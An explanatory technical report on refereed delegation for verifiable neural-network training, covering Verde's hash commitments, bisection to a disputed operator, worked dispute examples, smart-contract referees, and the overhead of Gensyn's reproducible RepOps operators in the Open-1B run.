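Arun and colleagues timed how long an Apple M3 processor took to hash a model's weights and Adam's stored values, all in 32-bit numbers. It took less than a second for DistilBERT (66 million weights), about 2.5 seconds for Llama-1B and about 15 seconds for Llama-8B. Hashing 20 checkpoints of Llama-8B would therefore take five minutes, which is negligible beside the training time. Hashing after each of 80,957 steps would take two weeks.

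These times leave out the tensors that pass between operators, although Verde's commitment covers them. In the main part of the Open-1B run, each step processes 4.7 million tokens, and the model represents each token by 2,048 numbers between layers. At 2 bytes per number, one such tensor takes up 19 gigabytes, more than the entire training state. Each of the 24 layers produces several tensors, so a full commitment to a step would take far longer than hashing the state. The trainer needs full commitments only for steps that end at a checkpoint, about 20 during training and 50 more during the dispute in the example above. It has to know in advance which steps these are, because it normally discards the intermediate tensors.

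Donaghy and colleagues hashed the state after every step, and it took just under 6 seconds however many machines they used. Each machine, or node, has eight GPUs and holds a complete copy of the training state, which the eight GPUs divide among themselves. Adding nodes gives each GPU fewer examples to process but leaves its share of the state unchanged. With the same batch size throughout, hashing took up a growing part of the running time:

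| Nodes | Hashing as a share of running time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 16.7% |
| 6 | 21.4% |

On Open-1B's six nodes, hashing took 6 seconds a step and added about 5.6 days to a run that took 27.8 days of active training. If the only aim had been to settle a possible dispute, the developers could have hashed the state at just 20 checkpoints, which would have taken two minutes. In a dispute, each trainer would then have had to repeat 4,262 steps, which would take about 26 hours at the run's usual speed of 22 seconds a step without hashing. Hashing every step makes sense for Open-1B because its developers want outsiders to be able to check any single step.

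It also shortens a dispute. The hashes for the whole run take up only 2.6 megabytes, and the referee can compare them to find the first mismatch without any rerun. Open-1B has a checkpoint every 100 steps, so a trainer would then rerun at most 100 steps to reproduce the disputed one. Much of the 6 seconds is spent copying data from the GPUs so that the main processor can hash it. Donaghy and colleagues plan to hash on the GPUs instead and expect this to remove nearly all of the delay.

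### When something goes wrong

An honest trainer that loses a checkpoint can recreate it by rerunning from an earlier one. In the example, a trainer that lost the state at step 28,336 would start from step 24,288 and repeat 8,096 steps in the first rerun instead of 4,048. Even a trainer that has lost everything can start again from C₀, though it would have to repeat much of the job.

Resuming from a checkpoint also requires the exact position in the training data. For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues save the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through it, the state of the random generator that mixes the sources, and any text left over from the last batch. Technical problems split their run into seven segments. Each later segment started from a saved checkpoint and repeated some of the previous segment's steps, so they could compare hashes to confirm that it had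 resumed correctly.

A mismatched setup is harder to fix. Two honest trainers with different copies of the data will produce different hashes, and the referee cannot tell a mistake from fraud. If the client's description is precise, the trainer that departed from it loses, but if it leaves something open, an honest trainer can lose because the referee made a different choice. The trainers can catch many such errors early by comparing hashes after the first few steps, but not all of them. Open-1B's batch size first changes after 4 billion tokens, so a mistake in that part of the schedule would not appear until about step 1,272.

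A dishonest trainer may also stop answering once it sees it will lose. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer that does not reveal a requested hash by a deadline fails the audit. Verde needs a similar rule, but its deadlines must leave time for the reruns. At 22 seconds a step, the first rerun in the example takes about 25 hours, the second 75 minutes and the third 4 minutes. A one-hour deadline for every round would disqualify an honest trainer, while a two-day deadline would let a dishonest one delay the result for most of a week. The client can avoid both problems by setting each deadline according to the number of steps to rerun and the speed of the slowest hardware it allows. It can also shorten the first rerun by asking for more checkpoints. With N = 100, that rerun would take about five hours.

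## Finding the disputed operator and deciding who is wrong

Once the dispute has been narrowed to one training step, the referee could settle it by rerunning that step. For Open-1B, the referee would have to download a 16.1-gigabyte checkpoint and process 4.7 million tokens, which took 48 GPUs about 22 seconds. Verde's second phase spares the referee most of this work by narrowing the dispute to one operator.

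### The graph of a whole training step

A client usually describes a network by its forward pass alone, in a standard format such as ONNX. Arun and colleagues extend this graph to cover the whole training step. Automatic differentiation software, such as PyTorch's autograd, supplies the backward pass. Each forward operator has a matching backward operator, which turns the gradient for the forward operator's output into gradients for its inputs. Many backward operators also need values from the forward pass, so the graph has edges that carry these saved values to them. The extended graph starts with nodes that load the training data and the previous training state, and ends with the optimizer's updates.

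As an example, take a network with a single layer and two weights, *w* = (1, 2). The training example is *x* = (3, 1), with a target of *t* = 3. The network's output is *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the loss is ½(*y* − *t*)², whose derivative with respect to *y* is *y* − *t*. The optimizer stores one number per weight, *v* = (2, 0). In each step it halves *v*, adds the gradient, and subtracts a quarter of the result from the weights. Leaving out the loss itself, which the update does not need, the extended graph has eight nodes:

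| Node | Operation | Uses nodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the example | none | *x* = (3, 1), *t* = 3 |
| 2 | Load the weights | none | *w* = (1, 2) |
| 3 | Load the optimizer's stored values | none | *v* = (2, 0) |
| 4 | Forward: *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ | 1, 2 | 5 |
| 5 | Backward: *e* = *y* − *t* | 1, 4 | 2 |
| 6 | Backward: *g* = *e* × *x* | 1, 5 | (6, 2) |
| 7 | Optimizer: *v*′ = 0.5*v* + *g* | 3, 6 | (7, 2) |
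| 8 | Optimizer: *w*′ = *w* − 0.25*v*′ | 2, 7 | (−0.75, 1.5) |

In a larger network, several operators often use the same tensor, and the backward pass adds up the gradients from those operators. Each addition needs its own node so that all trainers group the sum in the same way. Additions that combine gradients from several GPUs also need their own nodes. Verde's 2025 version covered only one GPU per trainer, so it did not need this second kind of node.

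### Node records

During the disputed step, each trainer writes a short record for every node. It contains:

- the nodes that supply its inputs
- the nodes that use its outputs
- the operator and its attributes, such as the learning rate
- the hash of each input tensor
- the hash of each output tensor

In the example, the record for node 6 lists nodes 1 and 5 as its sources and node 7 as its only user. Its operator is multiplication, its input hashes are H(2) and H(3, 1), and its output hash is H(6, 2). A record takes a few hundred bytes even if the tensors fill gigabytes.

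The input hashes repeat information from earlier records, since the output of node 5 is also an input of node 6. This repetition lets the referee judge one node without running any other part of the graph. In its later description of Verde, Gensyn reduces the record to inputs, operator and output.

### From one step to one node

The second phase starts from the two different commitments that the trainers gave for the end of the disputed step. It runs as follows:

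1. Each trainer hashes its node records and sends the hashes to the referee, in the order of the graph.
2. The referee builds a Merkle tree from each list and compares the root with the commitment that this trainer gave for the end of the step. A trainer whose root does not match loses.
3. The referee finds the first position where the two lists differ and announces it.
4. Each trainer sends its full record for that node, and the referee checks it against the hash in the list.
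5. The referee compares the two records and rules.

The lists must differ somewhere because their roots differ. As in the first phase, everything before the first difference is correct if one trainer is honest.

The lists can be long. The four networks tested in *TAO* have between 1,000 and 5,000 operators in the forward pass alone. Open-1B splits each step of its main phase into 288 micro-batches, groups of 16,384 tokens that one GPU processes at a time. If each micro-batch took 3,000 nodes, the step would have 864,000 nodes, and each trainer would send 28 megabytes of hashes.

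A binary search needs far less data. The referee asks each trainer for the two hashes directly below the root and checks that they combine to give the root. If the trainers' left-hand hashes differ, the referee continues down the left branch, and otherwise down the right. After 20 rounds it reaches the first differing record, and each trainer has sent little more than a kilobyte. Gensyn's later version of Verde also uses bisection at this level.

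Either way, the trainers have to hash every tensor in the step. *TAO* avoids this by repeatedly splitting the graph into a few consecutive slices. The provider commits only to the values that enter and leave each slice, and the challenger reruns slices to find the first bad one. In tests that split the graph in two each time, the challenger's reruns totaled 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes per dispute. Verde's trainers run the step only once in this phase, but they do much more hashing.

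### A dispute from start to finish

Suppose trainer A runs the eight-node step honestly. Trainer B flips the sign of one number in the gradient, so that the second weight grows instead of shrinking. B then carries out the rest of the step correctly:

| Node | Trainer A | Trainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 6: gradient *g* | (6, 2) | (6, −2) |
| 7: stored values *v*′ | (7, 2) | (7, −2) |
| 8: weights *w*′ | (−0.75, 1.5) | (−0.75, 2.5) |

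The first phase has traced the dispute to this step. Each trainer now sends eight hashes, and the referee confirms that each list produces the root its sender committed to. The two lists differ only in the last three hashes, so the referee asks for each trainer's record of node 6.

The two records have the same connections, operator and input hashes, but A's output hash is H(6, 2) and B's is H(6, −2). The referee asks for the two input tensors, *e* = 2 and *x* = (3, 1), and checks them against the input hashes that both trainers accept. It then computes 2 × (3, 1) = (6, 2) and hashes the result. The hash matches A's, so B loses. The referee doesn't check nodes 7 and 8, where B computed correctly from the wrong gradient.

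A can always supply the inputs, because it used them and can rerun the step to recover them. The referee needs only one copy that matches the hashes, so it doesn't matter if B refuses to send the inputs or sends false ones. The referee also doesn't have to download either output, because it hashes the output it computes.

### Other ways to reach the same false weights

B could have produced the same final weights, (−0.75, 2.5), by cheating elsewhere in the step, but the records would then differ in another field. The referee checks the structure first, then the inputs, then the outputs, because two outputs are comparable only if they come from the same operator and the same inputs. It has to run an operator only if the records match in everything except the output.

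B might replace the multiplication at node 6 with an operator that multiplies and then flips the sign of the second entry. B's output of (6, −2) would then be correct for the operator in its record. But the referee knows the client's graph has an ordinary multiplication at node 6, so it rules against B without computing anything. A's record passes because A took its operators and connections from the client's graph.

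B might also train on a poisoned example. With *x* = (3, −1) and *t* = −1, the output is 1, the error is still 2, and the gradient is (6, −2). B can then run every later operator correctly and still get the result it wants. The lists now differ at node 1, which loads the example. The referee has access to the training data and knows which example belongs to this step, so it can hash the right one itself. If it instead holds only the root of a Merkle tree over the data, it can ask each trainer for a membership proof, and only A's example is in the tree at that position.

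Instead of changing the data, B can claim that the optimizer's stored values were (2, −8) at the start of the step. Halving these and adding the correct gradient gives (7, −2). The lists differ at node 3, so the referee asks both trainers to prove that their version of *v* belongs to the starting checkpoint. That checkpoint's commitment is the root of the previous step's Merkle tree, where node 7 produced *v*. A sends that node's record and the three hashes that connect it to the root. B can't do the same, because the record in the tree contains the hash of (2, 0), and a different record would produce a different root.

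The referee also has to check the record's position in the tree, because otherwise B could send a valid proof for some other tensor from the same tree. The first step has no earlier tree, but the client supplied the initial weights, so the referee can hash them itself.

Finally, B could leave an honest record at node 6 and list a different gradient, H(6, −2), as the input of node 7. The first difference is then an input that comes from another node in the same step. The referee asks the trainers to open node 6. Both sent the same hash for it, so only one record fits, and that record gives the output as H(6, 2). The referee again needs only to compare hashes to see that A's input at node 7 matches this output and B's does not.

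### How much the referee has to compute

Arun and colleagues estimate that resolving a single operator can take the referee two orders of magnitude less computation and communication than rerunning the whole step. The table tests this estimate using the dimensions that Donaghy and colleagues give for Open-1B. It compares the computation for three operators with that for a full forward and backward pass over the same 16,384 tokens. It also compares the size of the operators' inputs, at the precision Open-1B stores them, with the size of the checkpoint that the referee would otherwise download.

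| Operator | Share of the computation | Inputs | Share of the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest multiplication inside a layer | 1/185 | 113 MB | 1/142 |
| Output layer | 1/16 | 592 MB | 1/27 |
| Optimizer's update of the output layer | very small | 3.2 GB | 1/5 |

The estimate holds for the multiplications inside the layers but not for the output layer, which computes a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. Even the output layer takes only about 1/4,700 of the computation in the whole step, which has 288 micro-batches. The download is harder to shrink because the referee needs the weights, their gradients and both of Adam's running averages to check the optimizer's update, a total of 12 bytes for each of 263 million weights.

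Arun and colleagues instead name the attention product as the largest operator in most transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. This operator multiplies a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys to score how strongly each token relates to every other. For *S* tokens and a width of *d*, it takes about *S* × *S* × *d* multiplications in each layer. The output layer takes *S* × *V* × *d*, where *V* is the vocabulary size. The attention product is therefore larger only if the text has more tokens than the vocabulary. Open-1B trains on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so its output layer is about 31 times larger.

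The referee can split any of these operators into smaller pieces and search again for the disputed one. In a matrix product C = AB, each column of C is A multiplied by the corresponding column of B, so a large product splits into many matrix-vector products. This split leaves the bits of the result unchanged because each entry's whole sum stays within one piece and is added in the same order.

For a text of 131,072 tokens, the attention scores of a single head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) would fill 34 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number. To check the scores for one query, the referee needs only that query and the keys, which take up 34 megabytes at 128 numbers per key. This agrees with Arun and colleagues' figure of dozens of megabytes per piece for long texts.

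Open-1B's output layer splits into 128,256 pieces, one for each token in the vocabulary. To compute one piece, the referee downloads 67 megabytes of inputs and a 4-kilobyte weight vector, then does 34 million multiplications instead of 4.3 trillion. The optimizer's update splits even further, since it treats each weight separately.

The trainers have to hash their tensors in a way that lets the referee check parts of them separately. If the record for the output layer held only a plain hash of the whole result, and the trainers later sent a hash for each column, the referee would have to download all 4.2 gigabytes to tell whether the column hashes belonged to the result they had committed to. If the tensor's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over its columns, the referee can check the column hashes against it directly. The weights need a separate tree so that the referee can check one weight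 vector without downloading the others.

Some operators can't be split into such small pieces. Open-1B's attention runs as one fused operator that converts some values to 8-bit integers one block at a time. The conversion depends on the whole block, so the referee could not reproduce a smaller piece without the rest of the block.

### More than two trainers

When more than two trainers take part, Arun and colleagues treat all those that claim the same output as one. However, the referee should reject a shared output only when every trainer that claims it has lost. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could copy the honest trainer's final hash, send false hashes for the earlier checkpoints and lose on purpose, causing the referee to reject the correct result.

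With *k* different outputs, repeating the two-party game until one output remains takes *k* − 1 games. Each game proves only that the loser was wrong, so a dishonest trainer can win several games against other dishonest trainers before it meets an honest one.

Arun and colleagues mention that combining some of the steps would be more efficient, though they don't work out how. One way is to compare all the trainers at once. Suppose five trainers, A to E, claim five different outputs. The referee looks for the earliest training step where any of them differ, and then for the earliest node within that step where they differ. At that node, A, C and E might share one record, while B and D each have another. If the records differ only in their outputs, the referee computes the operator once and eliminates every trainer whose hash doesn't match. The number of trainers on each side doesn't matter,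 so a single honest trainer would survive even if the other four all disagreed with it.

After a ruling, the remaining trainers agree on all results up to the disputed node. If one of them is honest, these results are correct, and the referee can continue from there. Each ruling eliminates at least one trainer, so five trainers need at most four rulings, or only one if all the false outputs originate at the same node.

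### What the ruling depends on

The referee relies on the hash function at every stage. If B could find two records with the same hash, it could commit to both and open whichever suited it. Similarly, if B could find two tensors with the same hash, it could use one as an input and send the referee the other.

The referee must also know the client's graph, initial weights and training data. Without the graph, it couldn't tell which of two operators belongs at node 6.

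The referee's operators have to return the same bits as the trainers', and a software update can easily break this condition. According to Gensyn, version 0.6.0 of its inference software changed the output bits of one normalization kernel, so some receipts from version 0.5.0 may fail a check under the current version, 0.8.0. If a referee upgraded its software and the trainers didn't, its result might match neither of theirs.

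A referee whose result matches neither trainer's hash should check its own setup before rejecting both, because one hash must match if at least one trainer is honest and all the software produces the same results. An operator that is faulty on one type of hardware is harder to notice, because the referee's result may then match only one of two honest trainers.

### A smart contract as referee

A client that acts as referee can run the disputed operator on its own computer. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes this arrangement for Judge, the company's system for evaluating AI models. If the client and the trainers don't trust one another with the payment, they may prefer a smart contract as referee, since neither side can influence its ruling. But the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs many smart contracts, has no floating-point arithmetic, so Arun and colleagues left a contract referee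 to future work.

A contract could imitate floating-point arithmetic with integers. To add two numbers, it would separate each into its sign, exponent and digits, line up the digits, add them and round the result. It would also have to follow every convention of the operator library, such as replacing subnormal numbers with zero. This would be expensive, because Ethereum's users pay for each operation in units called gas.

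Computing one entry of Open-1B's output layer takes 2,048 multiplications and about as many additions. If each multiplication-addition pair took 1,000 gas (an assumed figure), the contract would use about 2 million gas for that entry and 34 billion for the matrix-vector piece described above. A contract would therefore have to continue the search at least down to a single entry.

Open-1B's 8-bit multiplications would be easier because they sum only integers, which a contract can add exactly. The contract would still need floating-point arithmetic to scale the results and to compute the normalizations and optimizer steps.

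Other contract referees avoid the problem by searching down to one machine instruction. According to the documentation of Base, a blockchain that settles on Ethereum, the parties run the disputed program in a simple virtual machine and bisect the run until they find the single instruction on which they disagree. The virtual machine then runs that instruction on the chain to settle the dispute.

*opML* (2024) applies this design to machine learning. It compiles the same source code twice, once to run fast on ordinary hardware and once for a virtual machine based on MIPS, a simple processor design. Fixed-point arithmetic and software floating-point libraries keep the results consistent. A floating-point addition becomes a series of integer instructions, and the contract has to execute only one of them.

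Verde could add a search of this kind inside the disputed operator. The trainers would run the disputed piece in the virtual machine and search through its instructions. If each multiplication and addition together took 100 instructions, one entry of the output layer would take about 200,000 instructions, and the search would add 18 rounds. The operator would have to return exactly the same bits in the virtual machine as on the GPU, which is feasible because RepOps fixes the order and rounding of every operation.

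The contracts in *TAO* find the disputed operator but do not rerun it themselves. On an Ethereum test network, they took 11 to 13 rounds to find it and used about 2 million gas per dispute. To decide the dispute, they either check a proof from the provider or count the votes of a committee whose members rerun the operator. The vote is reliable only if most of the committee is honest, whereas refereed delegation needs just one honest trainer.

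Agatha and *opML* have contract referees for neural networks, but both predate Verde, and neither was built for disputes over training with RepOps. Gensyn does not appear to have published a contract referee for Verde. Gensyn's own blockchain, which the company's *Identity and settlement for agents and ML* describes as compatible with Ethereum's virtual machine, also lacks floating-point arithmetic.

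Gensyn's prediction market Delphi, which runs on that blockchain, takes a different approach. An AI model decides each market's outcome. According to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, the market's creator can choose an open model that runs on the company's reproducible software and produces a receipt. According to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, the receipt contains the model's name, the full prompt and a hash of the computation, and anyone can rerun the computation to check the hash. Someone who gets a different hash can show it to others, who can repeat the run. Neither description includes a contract that would recompute the disputed operator and correct the outcome.

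## What reproducibility costs

Resolving a dispute costs little compared with the training itself. The client's bill depends mainly on having to pay at least two trainers and on how much the reproducible operators slow down each trainer's entire run. Gensyn has published two sets of speed measurements for RepOps. The best training result from 2025 was 1.67 times the ordinary running time, while the 2026 results range from 5.2 to 12.2 times.

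### The 2025 benchmarks

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch 2.4, which used NVIDIA's cuDNN routines. They ran both in 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, and repeated the tests on four NVIDIA GPUs (the T4, the RTX 3090, and the A100 with 40 or 80 GB of memory). For training, they tried batch sizes from 2 to 8 and reported the worst result. The table shows the overhead, or extra running time, so 67% means that RepOps took 1.67 times as long as PyTorch.

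| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (LoRA) |

None of these GPUs had enough memory to train all of Llama-8B in 32-bit arithmetic. The last row is therefore for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

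DistilBERT did badly partly because its small size meant the fixed order of addition left more of the GPU idle. It also uses several operators that Llama lacks, such as GELU, and Gensyn had not focused on optimizing them.

The paper gives three different figures for the overhead of reproducible matrix multiplication. The introduction gives less than 30% for matrices larger than 1,024, and a later passage gives 30% to 60%. In the benchmark section, the overhead levels off at about 35% on the T4 and 60% to 70% on the RTX 3090. The benchmark figures are the most specific and probably the most reliable. For matrices of size 256, the overhead was around 200%.

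Training Llama-1B on the T4 took 374% longer with reproducible operators, the worst result in the table. Large matrix products don't explain this slowdown, because they took only about 35% longer on the same GPU. Arun and colleagues attribute it to the T4's smaller memory and lower memory bandwidth. A client who wants to predict how long a job will take should therefore time a few complete training steps on the intended hardware.

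Arun and colleagues concede that Srivastava and colleagues' method, which records rounding decisions, has a lower overhead, taking 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training for GPT-2. They argue that RepOps can make up the difference because it also works in low precision, where training is faster. Open-1B was the first large run to test this.

### Open-1B against compiled PyTorch

Donaghy and colleagues compared the speed of two RepOps versions of Open-1B with that of an ordinary 16-bit PyTorch version, which they wrote with the same architecture, training recipe and data order. The PyTorch version had the compiler switched on and used cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and a fused optimizer. One RepOps version used 16-bit arithmetic, and the other used the 8-bit multiplications of the real run. Each node had eight H100 GPUs, every step processed 4.7 million tokens, and no version hashed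 its state. The table gives tokens per second and, in brackets, how many times slower than PyTorch each RepOps version was.

| Nodes | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 (12.2) | 42,100 (6.8) |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 (11.4) | 82,700 (6.5) |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 (10.1) | 159,700 (5.8) |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 (8.8) | 217,500 (5.2) |

At these speeds, the ordinary version would process Open-1B's 400 billion tokens on six nodes in about 4.1 days, and the 8-bit RepOps version would take about 21 days. The actual run, which also hashed every step, took 27.8 days.

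Donaghy and colleagues also report utilization, the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model. PyTorch reached 40.5% on one node and 26.6% on six. RepOps reached 3.3% and 3.0% in 16-bit arithmetic, and 5.9% and 5.1% with 8-bit multiplications. The 8-bit figures overstate utilization because the calculation uses the H100's 16-bit peak, and the chip can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. The GPUs still drew about half their maximum power on average during the run, so low utilization increases the client's electricity use as well as the training time.

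The 12.2 figure is the fairer measure of how much reproducibility slows computation, because both sides use 16-bit arithmetic. The 6.8 figure compares the job Gensyn ran with the one a developer might otherwise have run. An ordinary version with 8-bit multiplications would probably be faster than the 16-bit one, widening the gap again.

Donaghy and colleagues chose 8-bit arithmetic for speed, but it made the model's loss drift slowly away from that of the PyTorch version. After 400 billion tokens, the two losses were about 0.2 nats apart, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in the probability a model typically assigns to the correct next token. Because the operators were slow and resources were limited, the team also trained on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size.

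### Why the gap grew

Most of the jump from 1.67 to 12.2 comes from a faster baseline. In 2025 both PyTorch and RepOps used 32-bit arithmetic on the same kind of circuit, so RepOps was slower only because of its fixed order of operations. By 2026 the PyTorch version was using 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second for this arithmetic, 16 times the 19.5 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

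Tensor cores round floating-point sums in a way that makes them hard to use in a library that must return the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs. RepOps' 16-bit version averaged about 33 trillion operations a second on each H100. NVIDIA rates that chip's ordinary 32-bit units at 67 trillion, so the kernels may well run mostly on those units. The 8-bit version can use tensor cores because its sums are integer sums, and Donaghy and colleagues say this is why it ran about 1.8 times as fast as the 16-bit version on one node.

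The 2026 baseline also used a compiler and a newer GPU. Since the two sets of benchmarks have no setup in common, they can't show whether RepOps itself became faster or slower. For a client planning a large run today, the 2026 comparison is more useful, because developers rarely train large language models entirely in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Adding gradients across machines

In the Open-1B table, a training step with 8-bit RepOps takes 6.8 times as long as with PyTorch on one node, but 5.2 times as long on six. The ratio falls because communication and other losses are a smaller share of RepOps' much longer steps, not because RepOps handles communication better. A PyTorch step takes 16.4 seconds on one node. Six nodes sharing the work perfectly would take 2.7 seconds, but they take 4.2, a loss of about 1.5 seconds. A RepOps step takes 112 seconds on one node and would ideally take 18.7 on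 six, but it takes 21.7, a loss of 3 seconds, or about twice PyTorch's.

The nodes' slow network connection delayed PyTorch more in relative terms. On a faster network, PyTorch would lose less time and the gap would probably stay closer to 6.8.

Part of RepOps' slowdown comes from the all-reduce, the operation that sums the nodes' gradients and gives every node the total. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, can do this by cutting the gradient into pieces and passing them around a ring. With *N* nodes, each node sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradient, which is always less than twice its size. But the order of addition depends on the number of GPUs and the method NCCL picks.

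Donaghy and colleagues fix the order by pairing the nodes. With four nodes, node 1 exchanges gradients with node 2 while node 3 does the same with node 4. Each pair adds its two gradients, and then the pairs exchange their sums. Every node ends up with

(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + (*g*₃ + *g*₄).

This takes only two rounds, but each node sends a whole gradient in each round. Four nodes therefore send two gradients' worth of data each, compared with 1.5 for the ring. With two nodes, both methods send the same amount. The measured times, for 804 MB per GPU, were:

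| Nodes | NCCL | Fixed order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 485 ms | 548 ms | 1.13 |
| 4 | 767 ms | 1,218 ms | 1.59 |
| 6 | 798 ms | 2,824 ms | 3.54 |

Six nodes are slow because six is not a power of two. The method adds the gradients of the first four nodes and the last two separately, combines the two sums, and then has to send the result back to the other nodes. Eight nodes need three rounds of about 0.6 seconds each, so they would probably finish in about 1.8 seconds, sooner than six. A client who can choose the number of nodes should therefore prefer a power of two.

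Even on six nodes, matching NCCL's speed would save only about 2 seconds of each 21.7-second step. The operators account for most of the rest.

### The bill for two trainers

Suppose a reproducible run takes *r* times as long as an ordinary one on the same hardware. Two trainers then cost 2*r* ordinary runs. If they end up in a dispute, each repeats a share *S* of the training, and the total becomes

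2*r*(1 + *S*).

With 20 checkpoints, *S* is 5.3%. The referee's work is small enough to leave out. The table applies this to the measurements above, still without hashing.

| Job | *r* | No dispute | With a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, A100, 32-bit | 1.67 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama-8B, LoRA, A100, 32-bit | 2.26 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama-1B, T4, 32-bit | 4.74 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Open-1B, six nodes, 8-bit | 5.2 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
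| Open-1B, one node, 8-bit | 6.8 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Open-1B, one node, 16-bit | 12.2 | 24.4 | 25.7 |

Hashing every step, as Open-1B did, would raise its six-node figure from 10.4 to 13.4.

Arun and colleagues write that the total overhead of refereed delegation is less than an order of magnitude. In their benchmarks, Llama-1B on the T4 is just within this limit, taking the equivalent of 9.98 ordinary runs when there is a dispute. Open-1B slightly exceeds the limit on six nodes and clearly exceeds it on one. The claim holds when the baseline is 32-bit PyTorch, but not when it is the compiled 16-bit version. A client who would otherwise train in 16-bit arithmetic should not use the first three rows to estimate the overhead.

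In the six-node case, the ordinary run would use about 4,700 GPU-hours. Two reproducible runs would use about 49,000, and a dispute would add another 2,600. The slower operators multiply compute by 5.2 and the second trainer doubles it, so faster operators could save the client far more compute than a more efficient dispute game. Each additional trainer adds as much compute as 5.2 ordinary runs but raises the chance that at least one trainer is honest. Random spot checks would avoid a full second run, but they give a different guarantee.

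Someone also has to pay for the dispute. Arun and colleagues note that trainers need to be paid for both the original training and their dealings with the referee, and suggest BoLD, a dispute protocol for blockchains, as a possible template. In a simple arrangement, each trainer would put down a deposit, and the loser's deposit would be used to reimburse the winner. For Open-1B, the deposit would have to cover at least the honest trainer's rerun, about 1,300 GPU-hours. If there are several opponents, each one's deposit should cover a separate rerun.

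### Determinism on one kind of hardware

If all trainers and the referee use the same GPU model and the same software, the computation only needs to be deterministic, which can add much less overhead.

Attention is one of the harder operators to make deterministic. In its backward pass, many processors inside the GPU add to the same gradient, ordinarily as each one finishes, so the order varies from run to run. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has a deterministic mode in which the processors take turns, so some have to wait. According to *DASH* (2026), this reduces throughput by up to 37.9%, so the work takes up to 1.6 times as long. *DASH* rearranges the work so that the processors wait less, which makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

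Yang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek made the whole training stack of its V4 model deterministic. DeepSeek also wanted each example's result to stay the same regardless of what else was in its batch. It replaced cuBLAS with its own library and mostly stopped splitting the inner dimension of matrix products. In the backward pass, each processor inside the GPU writes to its own buffer, and the GPU adds the buffers in a fixed order. The compiler disables optimizations that would change rounding by default. DeepSeek's matrix multiplication reportedly matches or beats the standard split version in most major cases, but this comparison covers only one operator, not a whole training step.

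Other work has given up more speed for a similar property. Yang and colleagues cite a set of inference kernels that multiply matrices about 20% slower than cuBLAS so that results don't depend on the batch. Their own Triton kernels return the same bits as cuBLAS on the H100, GB200 and GB300 while using tensor cores. For matrix shapes from real language models, and with the operation that follows built into the same kernel, they run at least as fast as PyTorch's compiled code.

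These results suggest that a fixed order of operations need not add much overhead when everyone has similar NVIDIA hardware. Much of Open-1B's overhead probably came from making very different machines produce the same results, and from kernels that could still be optimized. If the overhead were 20%, two trainers with identical GPUs would together use 2.4 times the compute of an ordinary run, or about 2.5 times with a dispute.

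Getting the same results on different vendors' hardware may not require as much overhead as RepOps adds. Rhyner and colleagues say older methods that make every sum exact could be up to 16 times slower than ordinary matrix multiplication. Their own method has a much lower overhead.

### Cryptographic proofs

Arun and colleagues estimated that a cryptographic proof takes 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, which made refereed delegation look thousands of times more efficient. The gap has since shrunk considerably for inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a particular model produced a particular response. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times per GPU across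 runs and 94 times at the heaviest load.

By comparison, two providers running Llama inference with RepOps on A100s would use as much compute as 3.2 to 4 ordinary runs, though the baseline is 32-bit PyTorch, which is much slower than the 8-bit system Anthropic used. FlashProve needs only one provider, who need not be honest. However, Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve proves an integer version of the model, whose results can differ from those of the floating-point version the provider runs.

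FlashProve does not cover training, which still takes far more computation to prove. Arun and colleagues cite work by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) in which proving one training step took about 15 minutes for a network much smaller than Open-1B. At that rate, proving 80,957 steps one after another would take 2.3 years.

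## Which hardware can take part

A machine can take part in refereed delegation only if it returns the same bits as the other trainers' machines and the referee's. Arun and colleagues point out that, by default, even two NVIDIA models such as the A100 and the H100 return different bits. The hardware a client can choose therefore depends on the operator library, and for RepOps the published evidence is much stronger for some devices than for others.

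### What RepOps runs on

In 2025, Arun and colleagues ran RepOps in 32-bit arithmetic on the T4, the RTX 3090 and the A100. In 2026, Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on H100s, using 8-bit integers for most matrix products, 16-bit numbers for the weights, and 32-bit numbers for normalization, the loss and the optimizer. They also released software that repeats single steps of the run on other hardware, including the x86 processors made by Intel and AMD.

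| Hardware | Formats | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA T4, RTX 3090, A100 | 32-bit | Benchmarks by Arun and colleagues (2025) |
| NVIDIA H100 | 8-bit integer, 16-bit, 32-bit | The Open-1B training run (2026) |
| Consumer NVIDIA GPUs, x86 and ARM processors, Apple GPUs | The same mixture | Donaghy and colleagues list them as able to repeat Open-1B's steps (2026) |
| AMD GPUs | None | Gensyn's documentation doesn't mention them |

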